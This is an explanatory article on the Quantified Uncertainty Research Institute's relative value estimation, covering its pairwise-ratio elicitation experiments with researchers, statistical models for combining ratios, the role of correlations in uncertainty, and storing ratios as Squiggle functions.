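# QURI's relative value estimation: comparing projects by ratios of value

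## Why a single unit of value loses information

Relative value estimation compares projects by asking how many times more valuable one is than another, and how sure the estimator is of the answer. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit, developed it mainly in 2022 and 2023 for funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. These funders have to compare very different projects. For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare nine large grants from a single year, including grants for a class of AI fellows, a series of policy seminars, and machine learning security research at Stanford. There is no obvious unit for measuring the value of all three. QURI proposed recording the ratio of value between each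 pair of items, along with the uncertainty in that ratio, instead of looking for such a unit.

Ozzie Gooen started QURI in 2019 to build software and do research to help other researchers reason better. Its full-time staff was tiny. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen (2026) names Nuño Sempere, who did research there for a few years, and Slava Matyuhin, who engineered Squiggle, QURI's programming language for estimating with probability distributions. By June 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given QURI over $650,000 and the Future Fund had given it $200,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*.

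Sempere wrote most of the early valuation work, out of irritation. In *Five steps for quantifying speculative interventions*, Sempere (2022) complained that longtermists (people who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority) might have to pick organisations by status, network effects or expert opinion. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, publishes cost-effectiveness figures for global health charities, but longtermist funders had no equivalent. They did not know how much good their last dollar did, so they had no threshold for judging a new grant. In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) estimated that the six people in that study would together end up granting several million dollars. He told people who distrust such calculations that the numbers need not be perfect, only better than whatever the funders would otherwise do.

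In December 2020, Sempere scored all of Gooen's posts on two web forums in *An experiment to evaluate the value of one researcher's work*. The Utility Function Extractor, a web app that turns a user's pairwise comparisons into one scale, followed in 2021. Sempere published the five steps in February 2022 and ran experiments on eliciting ratios from researchers that March and September. In May 2023, Gooen proposed relative value functions, which store the ratios as code, and in August QURI released Squiggle Hub, a website for publishing it.

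### One scale for unlike things

A value unit is a common measure for scoring many things. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy it is. Risk analysts use the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Longtermists sometimes use the basis point of existential risk, a 0.01-percentage-point reduction in the chance of a catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects. Outside a few fields, though, people seldom use any of these units to make decisions. A manager choosing between two job candidates, for example, doesn't score them in a unit. Gooen's explanation is that modellers who try to express their beliefs in a standard unit either give up or get poor numbers.

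Sempere's rating of Gooen shows both the appeal and the difficulty of using a single unit. He made up a unit, the Quality Adjusted Research Paper or Q, and defined it by examples. A thoughtful comment on a blog post was worth 0.0001 to 0.001 Q, a particularly good blog post about 0.01 Q, and a fairly valuable paper about 0.1 Q. A particularly valuable paper, such as *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was worth about 1 Q. Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory, was worth 1,000 Q or more. Sempere checked the whole scale by considering what he would trade, and he would probably give up each example for ten of the kind below it.

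The single unit helped him because he could compare each of the twenty projects with one fixed reference point instead of comparing all 190 pairs. It also let him estimate large differences in value in steps of ten, which he found much easier than estimating directly how many blog posts are worth as much as a foundational paper.

He also scored every project from 0 to 4 on many criteria, such as scale, neglectedness and novelty. He expected these to multiply together, so he planned to add the scores and exponentiate the sum. The results clashed with his intuitions, so he settled on a cubic formula that somewhat matched them. This meant the Q values were largely one person's intuition, and the rubric was not much of an independent check. Gooen, who had suggested the project and was also its subject, warned in comments that Sempere reproduced in the text that rubrics tend to make readers overconfident.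 Gooen also pointed out that nobody had interviewed the people the work was supposed to have helped.

The scale was hardest to apply at the top of Gooen's list. Sempere valued Guesstimate, Gooen's tool for building spreadsheets out of uncertain numbers, at roughly 10 to 100 Q or more, above everything else Gooen had done combined. He based this on a guess at the average worth of each of the more than 17,000 models that users had made with it. But his reference point was a good blog post at 0.01 Q, a thousand to ten thousand times less than Guesstimate, and he called himself very uncertain. He gave his own write-up 0.006 Q, between one forecasting post at 0.005 and another at 0.007. He evidently felt he could compare similar posts to within a fifth or so, but his estimate for Guesstimate was uncertain by a factor of ten or more. A list of single Q values doesn't show that some comparisons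 are much more certain than others.

He used the scale again on ten prize-winning forum posts, in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners*, but only "where possible".

### Many units and a rule book

A single unit works less well as the range of things being valued widens. Suppose someone wants to value all scientific research, with papers on malaria and AI transparency in the same table as books, talks and tweets. If the unit is the microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe), the malaria estimates become nearly meaningless, because the estimator first has to guess how a bed net affects the risk of human extinction.

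The natural fix, which the five steps describe, is to use several units and convert between them. The evaluator starts with a narrow unit for one kind of project, such as expected malaria deaths averted per dollar. Sempere prefers additive units, where twice the score means twice the good, because they can be summed over an organisation and divided by its budget. A forecaster's accuracy score is not additive, but it is easy to compute and still shows who forecasts best. The evaluator scores projects in the narrow unit, then multiplies by a conversion factor to get scores in a broader one. GiveWell already does this when it counts saving the life of a child under five as 117 doublings of one person's yearly consumption. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change counts a tonne of methane as thirty tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century. The last two steps are to settle or quantify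 the philosophical questions that block further conversion, such as how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a person's, and then to do more evaluations more cheaply.

Giving each cluster of items its own unit and converting between the units is laborious. GiveWell spent about $8.5 million in 2020 on salaries and other expenses, and its conversions cover only global health and development. Someone also has to choose the units before the estimating starts, when they know least about what will fit, and changing a unit later means redoing the estimates that used it. Some items fit no single cluster. A hobby like BASE jumping carries a risk of death and costs money, so it would need a place in two clusters.

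Each conversion also widens the uncertainty. A factory owner may know how many tonnes of a gas the factory emitted, be less sure how many tonnes of carbon dioxide that equals, and have very little idea how many QALYs it destroys. Sempere was fairly relaxed about this, pointing out that it may still be clear which of two projects is better even if both estimates span many orders of magnitude. He guessed that someone who had studied both projects in a pair would be 70 to 85% confident about which was better more often than 40 to 60% confident.

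Whether the published numbers preserve that confidence depends on how they record uncertainty. Sempere wanted the estimate in the narrow unit to include uncertainty about how much a project achieved, and the conversion factor to include uncertainty about how much that achievement matters. Two malaria charities share a conversion factor, so it cancels when one charity's value is divided by the other's, however uncertain the factor is. But if the evaluator multiplies everything out and publishes one wide range in QALYs for each charity, a reader can't tell that most of the width in both ranges came from the same factor.

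### $1 and $5, worked through

QURI illustrated the loss with the example of giving an average person $1, with the benefit measured in quality-adjusted life minutes. This benefit is hard to estimate because incomes differ enormously, and the exchange rate between money and health is uncertain even for one known person. Suppose an estimator gives a 90% interval of 0.001 to 100, meaning they think it 90% likely that the true value lies in that range. For $5, the same estimator multiplies both ends by five and gives 0.005 to 500.

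$5 is obviously worth more than $1, but a reader who has only the two intervals and treats them as independent will not reach that conclusion.

To see what the reader does get, the intervals need a shape. Squiggle reads an interval with two positive ends as a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the value follows the ordinary bell curve. That suits quantities whose uncertainty runs in multiples, and it makes the arithmetic short:

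1. In base-10 logarithms, 0.001 to 100 becomes −3 to 2. The centre is −0.5, which corresponds to a median of about 0.32 minutes, and each end lies 2.5 from the centre.
2. A bell curve has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so the standard deviation is 2.5 ÷ 1.645 = 1.52.
3. Multiplying by five adds log 5, or 0.70, to the logarithm. The curve for $5 therefore has its centre at 0.20 and the same standard deviation, 1.52.
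4. Dividing one value by the other means subtracting logarithms. The centre of the ratio is 0.20 − (−0.5) = 0.70. For independent quantities the variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the standard deviation of the ratio is √(1.52² + 1.52²) = 2.15.
5. The 90% interval for the logarithm of the ratio is 0.70 ± 1.645 × 2.15, or −2.84 to 4.23. Turned back into ordinary numbers, that is about 0.0015 to 17,000.

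On this reckoning $5 might be worth 17,000 times as much as $1, or less than a five-hundredth as much. The chance that $1 is worth more is the chance that the logarithm of the ratio falls below zero. Zero lies 0.70 ÷ 2.15 = 0.33 standard deviations below the centre, which gives 37%. (QURI's own figure is a rounder one third.)

Step 4 wrongly treats the two values as independent. Nearly all the uncertainty about each comes from uncertainty about what a dollar is worth, and the ratio between them is 5 whatever that turns out to be. If a dollar buys 50 healthy minutes, five dollars buy 250, and if a dollar buys 0.01, five dollars buy 0.05.

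The two intervals leave out the correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. If ρ is the correlation between the logarithms, the standard deviation in step 4 becomes 1.52 × √(2(1 − ρ)). The table below shows the results of the remaining steps for a few values of ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 90% interval for the value of $5 ÷ the value of $1 | Chance that $1 is worth more |
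|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0015 to 17,000 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.38 to 66 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 2.2 to 11 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | exactly 5 | 0 |

Even a correlation of 0.9 between two items leaves a 15% chance of a wrong answer to a trivial question. When the shared uncertainty is this large, a rough note that the items are "strongly related" isn't enough to compare them reliably, and it is easier to ask for the ratio directly.

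Subtraction goes wrong in the same way. With the correlation kept, $5 beats $1 by four times the value of a dollar, so by 0.004 to 400 minutes. With independent values the difference runs from about −80 to 480. (QURI printed −60 to 110 for this case. The top of that range looks too low, since $5 alone passes 500 minutes one time in twenty.)

This argument has less force for a funder who cares only about expected value, the average over all the possibilities. Correlation doesn't affect the difference between two averages, and five times the interval gives exactly five times the average, about 722 minutes against 144. But 144 is above the top of the $1 interval. With distributions this wide, the average comes mostly from the far upper tail, where the estimator has thought least. If the same person, on another day, writes "0.001 to 300" for $1 and leaves $5 as it was, the average for $1 jumps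 to about 850, which makes $1 appear more valuable than $5. Tripling one end is a small slip in an estimate that spans five orders of magnitude, and an estimator who scores items one at a time has no way to catch it, whereas nobody would make that slip if asked for the ratio of $5 to $1.

In principle, an estimator could score everything in QALYs and store a joint distribution, which records how the items' values vary together as well as how uncertain each one is. Every ratio could then be calculated correctly. Gooen argues that in practice, people who make lists in a single unit almost never record the correlations, and that it is hard for several people to build a joint distribution in pieces because they must first agree on a scale. The correlations matter most when comparing researchers in the same field, whose work shares most of its uncertainty, and this is the choice donors usually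 face.

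## Asking researchers for ratios: the app and two experiments

Sempere built the Utility Function Extractor to ask people for ratios directly. The app shows a user two items, and the user enters how many times as valuable the first is as the second, such as 10 or 0.01. The user then repeats this with other pairs, and at the end the app turns all the answers into one list of values.

### From pairs to a scale

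Fifteen items make 105 pairs, which is too many to ask about. The app chooses pairs by merge sort, a standard method for putting a list in order. It repeatedly splits the list in half until each piece holds one item, then merges the pieces back together. To merge two ordered pieces, it asks the user to compare the lowest remaining item in each, moves the less valuable one to the merged list, and repeats. The number of questions grows roughly as n log n for n items, and fifteen items need at most 45. The app never asks about a pair whose order already follows from earlier answers, so a user can't end up preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

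The sizes of the answers can still clash. A user might put A at 2 times B, B at 10 times C, and A at 100 times C, when the first two answers imply 20. To get a single figure, the app gives one reference item the value 1. It then finds every chain of comparisons from an item to the reference along which value only rises or only falls, and averages the results. Sempere gives an example with three paths from item B to reference item A:

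- B is 3 times X, X is 2 times Y, and Y is 10 times A, which makes B worth 60.
- B is 5 times N, and N is 4 times A, which makes B worth 20.
- The user compared B with A directly and answered 25.

The app takes the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. A geometric mean suits ratios because an answer ten times too high and an answer ten times too low cancel out. But it gives the three-step chain the same weight as the direct answer, even though each step in the chain can add error.

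### March 2022: fifteen documents

In March 2022, six researchers each spent one to two hours using the app to compare fifteen documents. The researchers were Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Gooen. The documents ranged from a forum comment to Shannon's paper on information theory, and included a wiki stub, several forum posts and the book *Superintelligence*. The reference item was *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper that Sempere considered very good but not unattainably so.

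He expected the six to agree well enough for their combined estimates to serve as a unit of research value. Forecasters could then predict how valuable the group would find a new project, and funders could pay for it accordingly.

The six did put the documents in fairly similar orders. One exception was a forum question about useful "low-information priors", which Zhang had written. Zhang thought it pretty valuable and Yagudin thought it hardly valuable at all. (Zhang was harder than most on the other piece he had written, so this wasn't simply vanity.)

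They agreed much less about magnitudes. The gap between the best and worst documents was 5.1 orders of magnitude for Moorhouse, a factor of about 130,000, and 12.6 for Leech, a factor of about four trillion. The average was 7.6. When a commenter, Hauke Hillebrandt, cited an argument that charities seldom differ by more than a factor of 100, Leech defended the wide range. He wrote that the wiki stub had 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, on an issue over 1,000 times less important, with 1,000 times fewer new points, which already makes eleven orders of magnitude. This calculation multiplies three round guesses, so if each is ten times too high, the product is a thousand times too high.

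Individuals also contradicted themselves. Yagudin's answers along one chain of comparisons were 2, 100 and 2, which multiply to 400, but when he compared the two ends directly, he answered 33. Leech tried to be consistent and mostly succeeded, yet one of his ratios came to 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

After this, Sempere put off the forecasting plan until he had better ways to elicit and combine the answers. He guessed that funders were just as inconsistent, and took that as a reason to do more of this work. Zhang was less hopeful. He said he had very little intuition for how much a piece of research had changed the world unless he had thought about it deeply, because most of the impact depends on whether a few specific things happened, such as a report changing one funder's decision. He admitted that this might be an excuse for his own bad orderings. But if he is right, people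 doing an hour of quick comparisons are mostly giving answers without a settled view. Participants also weren't sure what "value" meant, and some didn't know whether to count everything a document had led to or only its counterfactual value, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it.

### A regression for the same answers

The day after the results appeared, Ryan Carey suggested in a comment that the app should place every document on a logarithmic scale, at the positions that best fit all the answers at once. Jonas Moss, a statistician at BI Norwegian Business School, developed a model of this kind in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022) and ran it on the March data.

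Suppose a rater has a true value in mind for each item, and βᵢ is the logarithm of the value of item i. A perfectly consistent rater would compare items i and j by giving exactly the ratio of their values. A real rater gives that ratio multiplied by some random error. In logarithms, that becomes:

log(answer) = βᵢ − βⱼ + error

This is an ordinary linear regression. It fixes the reference item's β at 0 and finds the other values that minimize the sum of squared errors. In the example with three paths, this amounts to weighting each path by one over its number of steps, so the direct answer counts three times as much as the three-step chain. This gives B a value of about 28 instead of 31.

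The choice of questions matters much less under this model. It works as long as the comparisons link all the items, directly or indirectly, so the app doesn't need to prevent cycles and can ask the same question twice. The leftover error also measures how inconsistent a rater is. For five of the six raters, a typical answer missed the fitted ratio by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech the factor was about nine, which is odd given how careful he was. Moss traced this to a few wild answers. With four of his 36 answers removed, Leech was as consistent as the others.

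Moss was also more impressed than Sempere by how well the raters agreed. On a concordance score where 1 means perfect agreement, the group scored 0.70. As pairs, Leech and Yagudin scored 0.91, while Leech and Moorhouse scored only 0.40. Both readings of the data are fair. The score compares logarithms, and the documents differ in value by a factor of millions, so two raters can disagree tenfold about many of them and still score well, even though a tenfold difference matters a great deal when choosing between two similar grants.

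The uncertainty stayed large even after pooling the raters' answers. Leech's answers alone gave a 95% interval of 135 to 150,000 for how many times as valuable Shannon's paper was as the reference paper. One version of the model for all six raters gave 44 to 10,740. Moss doubted that this interval was the right width, since some documents are harder to judge than others and raters may have had different ideas about how soon someone else would have invented information theory.

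Moss advised raters not to try to be consistent, because an answer worked out by multiplying remembered earlier answers isn't a fresh measurement, and its errors are no longer independent. Sempere had suggested nearly the opposite, that participants should adjust their estimates until they were more consistent and only then talk to each other. Moss's advice makes sense if people already have a settled opinion and each answer is a noisy measurement of it. If they are forming the opinion as they answer, as Zhang's comment suggests, the useful part is noticing a contradiction and thinking about it, which averaging the answers skips.

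Moss later found that the statistical methods were old and, in a forum comment, called the estimation "essentially a solved problem since 1952", when Henry Scheffé published a paper on analysing paired comparisons. Scheffé's method recovers raters' opinions from their answers. It doesn't establish whether those opinions are any good, or how to handle items with negative values, which have no logarithm.

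### September 2022: nine grants

Sempere's second experiment used the nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, had made in 2018. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla took part again, joined by Daniel Filan and an anonymous participant. This time the app accepted ranges such as "1 to 10", and Sempere explicitly asked participants to estimate how valuable the grants had turned out to be, counting only counterfactual value. He also asked them to value the grant rather than the project, since some projects could have found the money elsewhere.

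Each participant spent two to three hours on the whole process. They read a briefing on the grants, then made two separate sets of estimates, one with the app and one by filling in a tree. The tree sorted the grants into five groups, such as AI governance and abstract alignment research. Participants compared each grant with a reference grant in its group, and each group's reference with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. One participant called the tree painful to fill in. It needs only about one answer per grant, but it has no loops, so contradictions can be found only by comparing its results with those of a second method.

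Using the second method, Sempere was very surprised to find many cases where the same person's two 90% intervals for the same grant didn't overlap. He headed that part of his write-up with the claim that the two sets "did not tend to overlap", but his table shows more overlap than this heading suggests. Of the 45 pairs of intervals, covering five researchers and nine grants, 26 overlapped and 19 did not. The pairs that didn't overlap were unevenly spread, with six for one researcher and only one for another.

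Nineteen pairs that don't overlap is still far too many. A good 90% interval misses the true value one time in ten, so the chance that at least one of two such intervals misses is at most one in five. When neither misses, both contain the true value and must overlap. Well-judged intervals should therefore have produced at most nine such pairs on average. One bad comparison with a reference grant can shift several intervals together, so these aren't 19 separate mistakes. But Sempere also thought the ranges were generally too narrow, with many spanning only a factor of ten. He suspected that some participants were giving a range for a grant's expected value, when he wanted the range of possible outcomes.

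Participants then compared their two sets and gave a best guess for each grant, scaled so that the nine grants added up to 100. Many put most of the value in one grant and rated several others close to worthless. One researcher gave 71 points to Oxford University's research on the global politics of AI and 21.2 to the runner-up, a scholarship grant for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov.

### Agreement after the discussion

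About a month later, the group discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. Leech had proposed something like this after the March experiment, expecting that large disagreements would often arise because one person knew a fact that another didn't.

The new estimates were much closer together. For the Oxford grant, the six intervals, from narrowest to widest, were 48 to 90, −16 to 54, 41 to 124, 20 to 180, 23 to 233, and 0.1 to 1,000. All six overlap, but only between 48 and 54, and the widest would overlap with almost any estimate.

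Sempere calls this convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. People who learn the same facts and reason well should end up closer together, but they can also converge because one person is persuasive or has high status, a risk Leech had pointed out when he proposed the discussion. These six were friends and colleagues of Sempere's, and all had read his briefing. Nobody knows the true value of the grants, so the answers couldn't be checked against it. Sempere suggested asking a separate group to estimate the same grants independently, which would at least show whether the agreement extended beyond one conversation.

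The two rounds are also hard to compare because the summary of the first guesses shows means and the summary after the discussion shows medians, which Sempere calls a methodological accident. The mean of a lopsided distribution can be far above its median, so some of the apparent movement may come from the switch. One of the six missed the discussion and only read the notes, and another had used only the app, not the tree. Some gave 80% intervals, or medians with no range. Sempere says he put off hosting the discussion partly because the first estimates didn't match, and that he would run the stages closer together next time.

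### Grants that might do harm

Some participants thought some grants might have done harm, and ratios represent harm poorly. If one grant has a value of −10 and another −1, the first is "10 times as valuable" as the second, although it does ten times the harm. A range such as "1 to 10", read as a lognormal, can't include zero or negative values.

Sempere hadn't planned for negative answers and was combining estimates with a geometric mean, which doesn't work when some are positive and some negative. He wrote that this "wrought havoc" on the combined distributions. He had already described a workaround in a June 2022 reply to a comment on the March experiment. He would build a mixture, a distribution that draws from each participant's estimate in turn, instead of averaging. A mixture can include negative values, but it takes more computing and doesn't make the original question easier to answer.

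The published figures still had errors. A reader noticed that the combined interval for Open Philanthropy's class of AI fellows went down to −73, although no individual researcher had gone below −2.4. In the same row, one researcher's median was 35, outside their interval of 250 to 320.

### Disputes over the method

The briefing was meant to save time, but it included some of Sempere's own opinions, which some participants found useful and others complained about. Sempere conceded that it might have anchored people, pulling their estimates towards his. He wasn't very worried, because forecasters also anchor on base rates (how often similar things have happened before), which does no harm if the base rate is accurate. Eli Lifland, who had commented on a draft, disagreed. He would want forecasters to find their own base rate, and Sempere would naturally think his own opinions were accurate.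 Lifland's argument is stronger, because an anchor makes people agree whether or not it is correct, which undermines the experiment's only evidence of accuracy. Sempere said that in a rerun he would keep the briefing mostly to facts and offer his opinions after people had made their own estimates.

One participant was sceptical of pairwise comparison. The combined results had surprised him, and he had no good intuition for how several lognormal distributions would behave when combined. In his view, the later agreement came from common sense and from people moving points between grants. The procedure for the final round supports this view, since Sempere had asked everyone to divide about 100 units among the nine grants, which some found easier than comparing pairs. The estimates that agreed best were therefore made on a single scale, after a conversation, and little of their agreement can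 be credited to the app. Another participant called the results "clearly mediocre" but a good place to start, since hardly anyone in the group had tried to value such projects before. Sempere recommended quick ratios for smaller decisions and explicit models of how a grant leads to its effects for larger ones. He also thought ratios might still be a good format for storing estimates, even if they are a poor way to collect them quickly.

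The longest argument was about whether to ask for ranges at all. One commenter would have asked only for each grant's expected value. He argued that ranges made the work slower and more error-prone, and said he had mostly looked at the single figures anyway. It also wasn't clear what a range described. Someone who thinks a research direction has an 80% chance of being useless could multiply their whole range by 0.2, or spread it out with most of the probability near zero. The reply was that both are legitimate, and that the spread-out version describes the possible outcomes, with an average that gives the expected value. But the researchers still needed to know which of the two to give, and Sempere admits he doesn't remember making this clear.

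In the forum discussion of *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, Moss said his main worry about the ranges was the mental effort they demand. He preferred to mix ratio questions with questions about which item is better, which are easier to answer but don't show how much better it is. He also thought a statistician could work out how uncertain people are from the scatter in their single-number answers. But a commenter on Moss's literature survey, *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics*, argued that ratios with distributions are much more precise, and that many of effective altruism's main decision-makers are sophisticated enough to give them.

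Scatter measures how much a rater's answers vary, which is a poor substitute for the uncertainty that QURI cares about, because a rater who is confidently and consistently wrong has no scatter. Moss's basic model also gives every comparison the same amount of error. He sketches a version in which each item has its own error, and the two items' variances are added when a rater compares them. But this version treats the two values as independent, which was the mistake in the example of $1 and $5. Raters can report that they are sure of one ratio and unsure of another only if they can answer with a range.

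## Storing the ratios as functions in Squiggle

The Utility Function Extractor app led Gooen to the storage problem. In a comment on the 2021 post about the app, he wrote that QURI probably wanted a function that people could query about any two items, instead of big tables of estimates. As with $1 and $5, a list that scores fruit in "pear equivalents" won't show that ten apples are exactly ten times as good as one. He wasn't sure what format would show this.

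An early notebook, *Relative value comparisons within clusters*, already filled a table by calling a two-item function once for each pair. Gooen's 2023 proposal made the function itself the thing to store. He called it a relative value function, and it has this form:

`fn(id1, id2) => distribution`

The function takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the value of the first divided by the value of the second. A reader can run it on one pair to get a single ratio, or on every pair to get the whole table.

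### Four items, three ranges

Gooen's example has four items: $1, $5, a 0.001% chance of death and a 0.005% chance of death. With shorter names, his Squiggle code comes to this:

```
ss(d) = SampleSet.fromDist(d)
usd1 = 1
usd5 = ss(usd1 * (4.7 to 5))
cost = ss(10 to 10k)
risk1 = ss(-1 * cost * usd1)
risk5 = risk1 * (4.7 to 5)
items = {usd1: usd1, usd5: usd5, risk1: risk1, risk5: risk5}
fn(a, b) = items[a] / items[b]
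```

The reference item is $1, with the value 1. $5 is worth slightly less than five times as much, because each extra dollar does a little less good. `cost` is the value in dollars of avoiding the smaller risk of death, and could be anything from 10 to 10,000. The risks are bad, so their values are negative, and the larger one is 4.7 to 5 times as bad as the smaller.

The helper `ss` turns a distribution into a sample set, a fixed list of random draws. Suppose three of the draws for `cost` are 40, 300 and 5,000. In those draws the smaller risk is worth −40, −300 and −5,000. If the multiplier is 4.9, 4.8 and 4.85, the larger risk is worth −196, −1,440 and −24,250. Squiggle divides the two lists position by position, so the uncertainty about `cost` cancels and the result is 4.9, 4.8 and 4.85 again.

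If Squiggle sampled `cost` separately for each item, the larger risk would appear to be 0.037 to 640 times as bad as the smaller one. The smaller risk would appear to be 0.0076 to 130 times as bad as itself.

Sempere disliked having to know which of these Squiggle would do. In the documentation for *squiggle.c*, his C estimation library, he gives an example that sets a to "1 to 10", b to 2a, and c to b/a. A reader can't tell whether c is exactly 2 or twice the ratio of two independent draws. His library makes the user write out each draw, which takes more code but removes the ambiguity. According to the documentation page Squiggle's *Dist*, Squiggle now creates distributions as sample sets by default, so the helper is no longer necessary. But the pairing is still easy to break. In Squiggle's source code, cutting off the extreme values of a sample set redraws the whole list at random, so it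 no longer lines up with any other list. An estimator who wants to rule out implausible values of `cost` has to do it before defining the risks.

The table below shows the 90% intervals that follow from the code, with the row item divided by the column item.

| | $1 | $5 | 0.001% risk | 0.005% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 0.20 to 0.21 | −0.1 to −0.0001 | −0.021 to −0.000021 |
| $5 | 4.7 to 5 | 1 | −0.48 to −0.00048 | −0.1 to −0.0001 |
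| 0.001% risk | −10,000 to −10 | −2,060 to −2.1 | 1 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| 0.005% risk | −48,500 to −48 | −10,000 to −10 | 4.7 to 5 | 1 |

Comparisons of money with money and of risk with risk are tight, while every comparison of money with risk spans three orders of magnitude.

Gooen also printed a table, with slightly different ranges, and two of its cells don't follow from his definitions. For the smaller risk divided by $5, he multiplied the cost by 4.8 to 5 instead of dividing, which makes the answer about 24 times too large. For the larger risk divided by $1, he gave the cost of the smaller risk without its minus sign, so a chance of death appears to be a benefit. Such mistakes are easy to make when filling in a table by hand, which is a good reason to have the code generate it.

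### Joining two groups

The same method works for whole groups of items. QURI's notebook *Google Sheets -> Squiggle Experiment* (April 2023) applies it to research papers and software. It converts estimates from one spreadsheet per group into Squiggle code, and multiplies every software estimate by a single factor, `blog_post_to_software`, with a range of 0.1 to 100.

Suppose two tools have scores of 2 and 6 within the software group, and a paper has a score of 1 within its own. The first tool is worth 0.2 to 200 papers, and the second is worth 0.6 to 600. But the second tool is worth exactly three times the first, because both values are calculated with the same draws of the factor.

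With twenty papers and twenty tools, this one line supplies all 400 comparisons between the groups. That saves a lot of work, but one bad guess shifts all 400, so agreement among the intervals isn't evidence that they're right. The notebook also lists items that QURI apparently meant to add, including a year's spending by various funders, the risk from AI in 2040, and one QALY each for a human, a chicken and a shrimp.

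### Whether one line of the table is enough

A commenter called Mart pointed out that any single line of the table seems to contain everything. To compare the two risks, take the value of each in dollars and divide:

value(A) / value(B) = [value(A) / value($1)] ÷ [value(B) / value($1)]

If this always works, the other lines are redundant and the estimator has been using a single unit, the dollar. Gooen replied that the equation requires the correlations between items, which single-unit lists usually leave out. Mart conceded and called the fully consistent version an "illusory edge case".

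Mart conceded too much, because `items` in the code is such a line, a single list of values in dollars. The function only divides one entry by another, which is Mart's equation, and it works because the entries are lists of draws in a shared order. These joint samples generate the whole table without losing information. Information is lost when the line holds separate distributions, since a reader who has only "−48,500 to −48" and "−10,000 to −10" and treats them as independent again gets a ratio of 0.037 to 640. So Gooen's claim that ratios hold more information than a single unit is true of the lists people usually publish, but not of a single-unit model that keeps its draws.

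Another commenter, David Johnston, asked whether the table was based on a single value function. Gooen agreed that the table was a way of presenting one, as long as the distributions were joint. He wanted a practical way to store it.

The rest of a printed table does add something to a line of separate intervals, namely the correlations. If the values are lognormal (up to a minus sign), a reader can even work them out. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of the logarithms of two items' sizes in dollars, and s₁₂ the standard deviation of the logarithm of their ratio. Then the correlation between the logarithms is

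ρ = (s₁² + s₂² − s₁₂²) / (2 s₁ s₂)

For the two risks, s₁ and s₂ are both about 0.91 in base-10 logarithms and s₁₂ is 0.008, so ρ is 0.99996. It is easy to estimate that one risk is "4.7 to 5 times as bad" as the other, but hardly anyone could come up with 0.99996 by thinking about risks of death.

Johnston also doubted that anyone needed ratios, because choosing between two items only requires knowing which is better. Ratios are useful for extrapolating to new items, but the code for a 0.001% risk doesn't give the value of a 0.01% risk unless someone adds a rule connecting them, and then the extrapolation comes from the rule. Gooen answered that people often need to know how much better one thing is, for example to estimate the harm of twenty people going blind from the harm of one. That is a fair point, but the example depends on the kind of rule Johnston said was missing, in this case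 multiplying by twenty.

### Averaging the ratios

Taking the average of a cell can mislead a funder who wants the most expected value. Suppose X is either ten times as valuable as Y or a tenth as valuable, with equal probability. The average of X/Y is (10 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 5.05. The average of Y/X is also 5.05, so each item appears to be about five times as valuable as the other.

This is a version of the two-envelopes paradox. One envelope holds twice as much money as another, and you pick one without looking. The other envelope holds either double or half your amount, which averages 1.25 times as much, so it seems you should swap, and then by the same argument swap back. Ackermans (2025), in *Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox*, finds nothing wrong with the 1.25 as an average of the ratio. The mistake is to use it for the decision. The relevant quantity is the average of one amount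 divided by the average of the other, and the distribution of X/Y doesn't determine that:

| Values in the two equally likely cases | Average of X | Average of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Y is always 1, X is 10 or 0.1 | 5.05 | 1 |
| X is always 1, Y is 0.1 or 10 | 1 | 5.05 |
| X is 10 and Y is 1, or X is 1 and Y is 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

X/Y has the same distribution in all three rows, even though X is better in the first, Y is better in the second, and neither is better in the third.

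This problem is severe in the four-item example. The average cost of the smaller risk is about $2,870, but the cell for the inverse ratio gives $1 an average value of 0.0287 risks, which makes the risk worth only $35. Paying $1,000 to avoid the risk is therefore worthwhile by the first figure but not by the second. The $2,870 is also hard to estimate by sampling. Squiggle's editor uses 1,000 draws by default, as *Announcing Squiggle Hub* explains, and with that many the standard error is 28% of the average because a few huge draws have a large effect on it.

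Averaging the items first and then dividing gives the same answer in both directions, but that answer still depends on the line that sets $1 to 1 in every draw. If the code set the smaller risk to −1 instead, the answer would be $35.

According to Ackermans, it is safe to divide everything by some quantity when that quantity's expected value is the same in every case the calculation distinguishes. A dollar fails this test if the exchange rate is uncertain because incomes differ. Suppose a risk of death is equally bad for a poor person, who would pay $10 to avoid it, and a rich person, who would pay $10,000. The average price is $5,005. But a dollar does a thousand times as much good for the poor person. Averaged over the two people, a dollar is worth about 0.05 of a risk, so the risk is worth about $20.

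Johnston also objected that value depends on context. "The value of $5" might mean $5 for the speaker or $5 for someone very poor, and each item tends to bring its own context with it. Comparing $10 million with a child's life could give one answer in the contexts where people usually discuss $10 million, and another in those where they discuss saving children. On this view, each column of the table is a context, so a cell need not be the reciprocal of its mirror image. Gooen replied that items need precise definitions, which could name a set of contexts, and that many ratios depend on context less than values in a unit do. He gave the example of $5 against $1, where income hardly matters. Income matters a great deal when comparing $5 with a risk of death, so the definition has to specify whose dollars they are.

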